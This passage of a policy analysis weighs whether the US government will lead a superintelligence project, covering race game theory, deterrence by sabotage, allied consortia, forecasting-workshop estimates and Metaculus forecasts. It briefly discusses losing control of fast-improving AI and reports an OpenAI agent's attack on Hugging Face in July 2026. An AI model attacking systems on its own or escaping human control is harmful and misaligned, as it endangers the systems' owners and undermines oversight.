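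Winning the race would bring its own dangers. An AI that could overwhelm every army must have improved very quickly, and people would find it hardest to control while it was improving that fast. If people did keep control, the few officials or executives in charge could use the AI to overpower Congress and the courts, which would defeat the purpose of a project meant to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could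 provide enough assurance.

That threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leads each side to choices that leave both worse off than mutual restraint would. An official who believes the United States could win and keep control of the AI is in effect assuming a payoff of about 12, but the model can't be used to test that belief.

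Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the better choice. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the choice, as would an added risk of, say, 15% that the project itself starts a war.

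The strongest reply to these arguments for restraint is that fear of coming second can outweigh them. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe might be, because a disaster that a rival would cause anyway gives a country no reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement is largely over whether one country's restraint can change what the other does.

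Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to police than ordinary AI, because a project to build it would stand out and no economy would depend on it yet. That is doubtful in 2026 because the leading labs pursue superintelligence by training the same models they sell to customers. A separate state project would be easier to single out and forbid than the labs' work.

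### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject the commission's plan, but they expect threats, more than treaties, to prevent it. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. China would try to stop it, and could plant insiders to corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, or, as a last resort, fire missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

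A government could try to protect its project by burying the data center. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. The paper recommends instead that countries agree not to fortify data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. It also recommends that governments state which acts would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

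This argument applies to any project that might give one country dominance, whoever owns it. But a state project that declared this goal would be a much clearer target than a company selling office software, so private ownership gives some protection. That protection would shrink if a lab began automating its own research at full speed or if the Pentagon took over much of its computing.

History only partly supports the idea. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, an example Hendrycks and colleagues cite, but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The clearest cases of countries wrecking nuclear projects, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, involved countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can.

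Deterrence also needs a clear trigger. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research speeds up gradually, so a government might strike too early or realize too late. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and disrupt it. Security may meet both conditions while training needs huge, visible data centers, but that could change.

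Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt. They rated the risk of each kind of catastrophe in four possible futures.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse by others | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
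| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are judgments by people with a preferred answer. Their comparison of the first two rows is still useful, because they do not think state control would make AI easier to control. They think it would mainly make dangerous models harder for terrorists to get, while increasing the risk of war and of permanent authoritarian rule. A national project would also have to keep its lead, find enough computing power and turn better AI into a military advantage, and it could fail at any of these.

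### Sharing the project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint project of the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies that pay more get more work and earlier access. The paper ranks this option against private labs and a purely American national project on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. Private labs rank above the national project on feasibility, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, and below it on security, safety and legitimacy.

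A coalition project's main advantage in a race would be a bigger lead. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a coalition that included those countries could outbuild any rival. By the logic of Armstrong's model, a larger lead leaves more room for caution. Allies would also make a surprise attack harder to organize and a secret training run harder to hide, and the project could reassure Beijing by sharing some of its internal safety reports.

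The best objection is that Beijing might find a united coalition more frightening than a lone American project. The plan excludes China and would eventually sell the best chips first, or only, to the partnership. A bigger lead makes the leader more relaxed but gives the country behind more reason to fear it. Armstrong's model leaves out the risk that this fear leads to an attack, because its teams cannot attack each other. The check from allies is also weak, because the US government would probably make the final decisions and the allies could do little except complain or leave.

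Leaving would matter if the allies had an alternative. They could combine their chip companies, researchers and cheap electricity in a project of their own, though Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection. Washington's behavior since 2025 has made European governments more interested in independence from the United States and warier of joint projects that Americans control.

### Predictions that help bring about a race

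Some people, including Leicht in March 2025, argue that talk of a state project could cause one. In Leicht's account, when prominent people call a government takeover inevitable, think tanks and officials stop asking whether it is a good idea and start planning how to do it. The plans then attract money and staff, which makes the takeover more likely. He calls this securitisation, the movement of decisions about AI from civilian hands into national security.

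Many of the people making the prediction could benefit from it. Established labs could use security requirements to shut out newcomers, and defense contractors could win long contracts. Safety advocates could find it easier to persuade Republicans to control AI as a weapon than to regulate it as a product. Leicht does not claim that these people are insincere, and their prediction could be right even if they benefit from it.

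In a trust dilemma, the same thing could happen between countries. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a Chinese leader who sees a 20% chance of American restraint should hold back. If a call for an American Manhattan Project lowers that estimate to 10%, the leader should race, even though the United States has built nothing. American officials would then see a Chinese project and conclude that the commission had been right.

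Something similar happened in the Cold War. American politicians in the late 1950s warned of a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles, but the Kennedy administration went ahead with a large missile buildup.

Leicht's evidence that a takeover was not under way is now partly out of date. He cited small Pentagon contracts and President Trump's description of the Stargate data centers as a civilian project. The government has since tried to blacklist a frontier lab and moved to restrict research on codes. But it did so as a customer and a regulator, and it has not announced a frontier training run. Predictions are also not the only explanation for its actions, because AI that can break into computer networks would have drawn in the security agencies anyway.

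Neither country is known to have started a crash program in the two years after the commission's report. Beijing has so far steered its companies rather than merging them. That counts against the idea that a public call for a race is enough to start one, though a rival can easily ignore a recommendation. If Congress funded the project and construction began, Beijing would have much more reason to respond.

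## Base rates and forecasts of a government-led project

In a 2025 workshop, eleven forecasters and policy experts gave a 34% chance that a US government project will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who ran the workshop, knew of no earlier forecast that combined a structured method with expertise on the US government. To get a base rate, they counted past technologies, then had the panel debate the count and recorded how much the participants still disagreed. The workshop's numbers imply about a 16% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies will run such a project, and at most a few percent that the military will run it in its own laboratory.

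### What the panel had to forecast

Anderson-Samways and Delaney call a project state-led only if the government both controls the training and possesses the finished model. They require both because AI can cause harm during development as well as after release. The government would not have to manage the training day to day, as long as it had the official power to start and stop it. The definition concerns only the underlying model, so a project would still be state-led if an agency trained the model and connected a company's software to it. A company's model inside government software, such as ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, does not qualify.

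The panel estimated the chance that a state-led project would build AIR-10, the system that speeds up research tenfold, assuming that an American developer builds it by the end of 2035. A government would not count if it closely supervised the company that built the system, bought or seized the system the day after it was finished, or later built something stronger. The Pentagon could therefore end up with the best AI in the world even if AIR-10 did not come from a state-led project.

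### What 35 earlier technologies suggest

To give the panel a starting point, Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 technologies that Americans developed, sorted them into five reference classes, and calculated the share of each class that the government led. The last column of the table is inferred from these percentages and gives the smallest whole numbers that produce each one.

| Reference class | What it contains | State-led share | Smallest matching count |
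|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions that spread through the whole economy | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious science | Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US economic output | 78% | 7 of 9 |
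| Past AI | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% | 3 of 13 |

The smallest counts add up to 42, so some of the 35 technologies must belong to more than one class. The atomic bomb, for example, fits the descriptions of at least three. Because of this overlap, the five percentages are not independent evidence. The classes are also probably small. In a class of eight, relabeling one technology would move the share by about 12 points.

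Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave participants a tool to weight each class by how relevant they thought it was to AIR-10. With equal weights, the tool gives a 59% chance of a state-led project, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%. A plain average of the five shares is 52%.

The tool gives a higher figure because it uses a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of state leadership and adds up the effects for a technology that has all five. Suppose the government had led 40% of technologies with no special features, 60% of those that were only dual-use, and 60% of those that were only megaprojects. Averaging would give a dual-use megaproject a 60% chance, while a regression would add 20 points for each feature to the 40% baseline and give 80%. In the real data, the record of past AI lowers the estimate, so the regression is only seven points above the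 average. The range is very wide because 35 cases are too few to separate the effects of five features.

Other weights give very different answers. The next table uses plain weighted averages, so the tool's own results would differ somewhat.

| Weighting | Average state-led share |
|---|---|
| Ambitious science and megaprojects only | 71% |
| Past AI left out | 60% |
| All five classes equal | 52% |
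| Megaprojects left out | 46% |
| Half the weight on past AI, the rest shared equally | 41% |
| General-purpose technologies and past AI only | 32% |

There is a good case for giving megaprojects less weight. Governments might be expected to lead them because a government can outspend any single company, but private companies built OpenAI's Abilene data center, which cost roughly 0.1% of US output (now a little over $30 billion). Past AI is the closest match in subject, but many of those models were cheap research projects that no government had any reason to run, so their record is a weak guide to a system that might cost tens of billions of dollars.

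The dataset also leaves out technologies that other countries developed or helped to develop. This rule removed electricity, railways, the steam engine and the automobile from the general-purpose class. Private inventors and companies built most of these, so including them would probably have lowered the 40%. It also removed the Human Genome Project, which governments led, from the dual-use class.

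A separate count, *Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, credits the government with 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28%, using fractions where several parties shared the work. Its definition of control is looser, because the government needs to make only half of the important decisions and does not have to own the result. A looser definition should produce a higher share, so the choice of cases seems to matter more than the definition. The result also depends on the date assigned to each technology. The airplane looks private if dated to the Wright brothers, and much less so if dated to the bombers and jet engines of the 1940s.

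### Eleven people, three hours

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. Between them, the policy experts had worked at the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

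The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts forecast, see each other's answers and revise their own. IDEA does not push them to agree. Participants first wrote down private forecasts and reasons, then read everyone else's under pseudonyms. Next they saw the historical data and the weighting tool. After a discussion led by a facilitator from the RAND Corporation, they gave their final forecasts. Each participant also gave a 90% range for where they thought an ideal forecaster's forecast would fall, given all the available information.

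The final estimates averaged 34%, with an average range of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. That gap could easily be chance, because in a group of five, one person changing their estimate from 20% to 60% shifts the average by eight points. Three other ways of combining the answers did not change the result dramatically.

Seeing the data and each other's arguments changed participants' forecasts only slightly. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, and those who named a reference class most often named megaprojects, the class that has held up worst since. Their first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their last ones, and the average width of their ranges went from 49 points to 50. The 34% is therefore an average of forecasts that still differed, and it may not match any participant's own forecast.

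### The reasons on each side

Participants who expected a state-led project mostly pointed to national security. Three thought the US government would feel forced to act if China seemed close to matching American AI. One cited the government's record of leading the development of risky technologies, and another replied that there had been fewer such cases since the Cold War.

The reasons for doubting that a government would lead the project were more varied. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role because it holds pro-market principles or lacks the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow government could organize a project. Three expected officials to acquire the system only after a company had built it, and one doubted that the government would spend enough to compete.

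Much of the disagreement comes from different views about when AIR-10 will arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a state-led project has a 10% chance of producing AIR-10 if the system arrives by the end of 2028, and a 45% chance if it arrives later. Someone who thought the early date 31% likely would put the overall chance at 34%, like the panel. Someone who thought it 60% likely would put the overall chance at 24%.

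METR's November findings on automated research at Anthropic make the early date look more plausible than it did at the workshop. No American agency has announced a frontier training run. Both points should lower the estimated probability of a government-led project. A severe security shock would raise it, because Congress might then approve spending that it would refuse in a normal year.

### Which form, and who would run it

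Participants also split their estimates among five forms of state-led project. They estimated a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a state-led project, given that it succeeds. The last column shows the estimate for each form multiplied by 46% and rounded.

| Form of project | Chance | Chance with military or intelligence control |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | 6% |
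| Single private contractor | 9% | 4% |
| Government lab | 4% | 2% |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | 2% |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | 1% |
| Any state-led project | 34% | 16% |

The consortium came first because four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. A consortium might also need coordination more than money, which would avoid a fight in Congress. One participant mentioned the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, a promise to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to advanced AI first, and to help it instead. Two others thought rivalry between the companies would hinder a consortium.

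A single company might volunteer for a contract to get money and legal protection, or because it feared harsher treatment later. Legal compulsion scored lowest, partly because companies are already trying to build AIR-10. Five participants said a rival's breakthrough would make compulsion more likely. Defense Secretary Hegseth's 2026 threat against Anthropic showed that officials will at least talk about compulsion, but he wanted different terms for an existing model, not a new one.

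Four participants thought a government lab unlikely because such labs are far behind companies in computing power and especially in talent, and aren't trying to catch up. One thought the government could get around this by banning the work at private companies and hiring their staff, or by nationalizing a company before the final project began. Seizing a company during the project would count as nationalization, which happened in none of the 35 historical cases. Two participants thought officials were more likely to act after seeing an impressive result, which would be too late to count.

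The military's share was below half because the Energy Department has more high-performance computers than the Pentagon and more experience running laboratories with private partners, and because military control might exclude foreign researchers. In favor of military control, four participants argued that national security would be the main reason to start a project, and three cited the Pentagon's large budget. The policy experts put military or intelligence control at 53% and the forecasters at 40%.

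The chance of a lab run entirely by the military is therefore about 2%. It would be 4% if every government lab project were military. Including nationalized companies would raise the 2% to about 4%. The calculation assumes that the military's share is the same for every form of project. That share is probably lower for government labs, since the Energy Department already runs the obvious candidates, and higher for contractors, since the Pentagon is used to hiring them. Most of the 16% comes from projects in which companies would still do much of the work.

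Historical base rates would support a higher figure for military control. Across the five reference classes, the military or the intelligence agencies ran an average of 77% of the state-led projects, which would raise the 16% to 26%. Participants did not see the 77% average because Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not yet calculated it.

### A threshold that officials might miss

The estimate also depends on a single milestone, a tenfold speedup in research (AIR-10), which the government may not be watching for. The speedup would happen inside a company and might look from outside like a run of good product releases. One participant wrote of the threshold, "So I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention." Several thought officials would care more about a later milestone, closer to superintelligence.

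If they are right, the 34% could be too high for AIR-10 and too low for the system that follows it. A company could build AIR-10, officials could learn what it does, and the state could then lead the next project, which would start with much better tools than any government has now. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest further study of such cases, and of the case where the government acquires AIR-10 without having directed its development.

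Little evidence exists on how accurate such forecasts are. The IDEA protocol is too new to have a long track record, though the workshop paper cites two studies suggesting that the older Delphi method can work over decades. The only study it cites on skilled forecasters' long-range accuracy covered variables that rarely change, which makes it a poor match for a race between AI labs. The true range is probably wider than 11% to 61%. The workshop covered only the United States, so it gives no estimate of how likely Beijing is to lead a project.

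### What the Metaculus crowd expects

The workshop study quoted a 2025 estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, that a government project had a 13% chance of developing the first "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) was 15% for a government project and 76% for a for-profit company.

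On other Metaculus questions, forecasters in 2026 gave a government project an 11% chance of developing the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a for-profit company an 87% chance. In mid-2025 the figures were 11% and 90%. The forecasts barely changed over a year that included the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This stability is weak evidence, because only about a hundred people answered each question and volunteers do not always update old forecasts.

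The Metaculus crowd's 11% is about a third of the panel's 34%, even though the Metaculus question also counts a Chinese state project, which should raise the forecast. No weighting of the five historical classes gives a figure as low as 11%, because even the lowest class, past AI, has a share of 23%. Anyone who forecasts 11% must think the historical record is misleading or expect AGI to arrive before any government can organize itself. The professional forecasters in the workshop, at 28%, were closer to the crowd than the policy experts were.

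Volunteer forecasters expect governments to attempt an AGI project. Their median launch date on Anthony's (2020) question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, was November 2027 in October 2025 and February 2028 in 2026. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), forecasters gave a 20% chance of that happening before 2029.

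These answers fit together if people expect a government project to start but lose to private companies. In 2026 the median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, almost three years after the expected launch. The Manhattan Project took about that long to build a bomb, but it had no private competitor with a head start. The forecasters may also picture a project that pays companies and leaves them in charge. Different people answered each question, so the pattern could also be a coincidence.

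### Aschenbrenner's Project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies to form a coalition.

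He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than soldiers marching into the labs. It might be a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily". Under the workshop's definitions, that would probably count as a consortium, the form the panel thought most likely, at 14%.

He argued that private labs could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no democracy would leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's command. He answered doubts that the government could act fast enough by citing Covid, when officials dismissed the danger until March 2020 and then shut down the country and spent trillions within weeks. But much of that money went out as payments and loans, which a government can send quickly, while a large data center takes about two years to build.

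By May 2026, most of the Aschenbrenner predictions about technology and infrastructure that Dubach (2026) examined in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* had come true or were on course. The political predictions had mostly failed so far. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a government-led project. These results are provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

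Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change minds, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to that. Washington responded with a voluntary accord, outside auditors and secret work on safety measures. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the security agencies would become much more involved, but he was less accurate about the form their involvement would take, since they used the powers of a customer and a regulator.

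*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. He expected them to trail the frontier by a couple of years, but the best are about four months behind. That weakens the case for a government-led project, because securing the American labs would do less to keep powerful AI from rivals.

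### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. In October 2027 a committee of company and government officials takes over the main decisions. The writers did not claim that each step was likely.

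In the slower of the story's two endings, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies. Most of their computing power is then sold to OpenBrain. This goes far beyond the law's main use, giving government orders priority.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures' assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It moved the leap from automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If politics slowed at the same rate, the committee that the scenario places in October 2027 would arrive around February 2029. The assessment dates from February 2026, before unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and the pace may have picked up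 since. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had thought the scenario too fast, reported that AI Futures moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

Another error in AI 2027 matters more for the government's role. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the same team now estimates that the real gap between the top American companies is zero to two months. A president who wanted to merge the industry around one company would have trouble choosing it, and the losers could argue that they were just as good. The narrow gap makes it less likely that the government would favor a single company, as it does in the scenario, and makes a consortium more likely if the government acts at all.

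### Shares, seizures and softer control

The political mood has shifted in one respect since the workshop, when three participants thought the climate ruled out nationalization. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that a partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The following month, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% share for US sovereign funds.

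A government shareholding would not make a project state-led, because an owner of 5% cannot stop a training run and has no right to a copy of the model. The shareholding might strengthen private control, since a government that profits from a company's growth has a reason not to interfere with it.

Some on the political left still demand outright seizure. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called in November for expropriating the AI companies and complained that readers had mistaken his earlier column for a plea to rescue them. Other writers object to the nuclear weapons analogy, which makes a takeover seem natural. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the analogy is misdirecting AI policy.

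In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued that government consolidation of frontier AI was legally, politically and practically unlikely. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion in private money and employed tens of thousands of people, unlike nuclear research or any previously nationalized industry. They expected Washington's control to grow in other ways. Their forecast had no probabilities, but it has fared well. By December 2026 officials were informally approving releases and had reportedly gotten companies to pause their research on codes, though the workshop's definition would still count the models as private.
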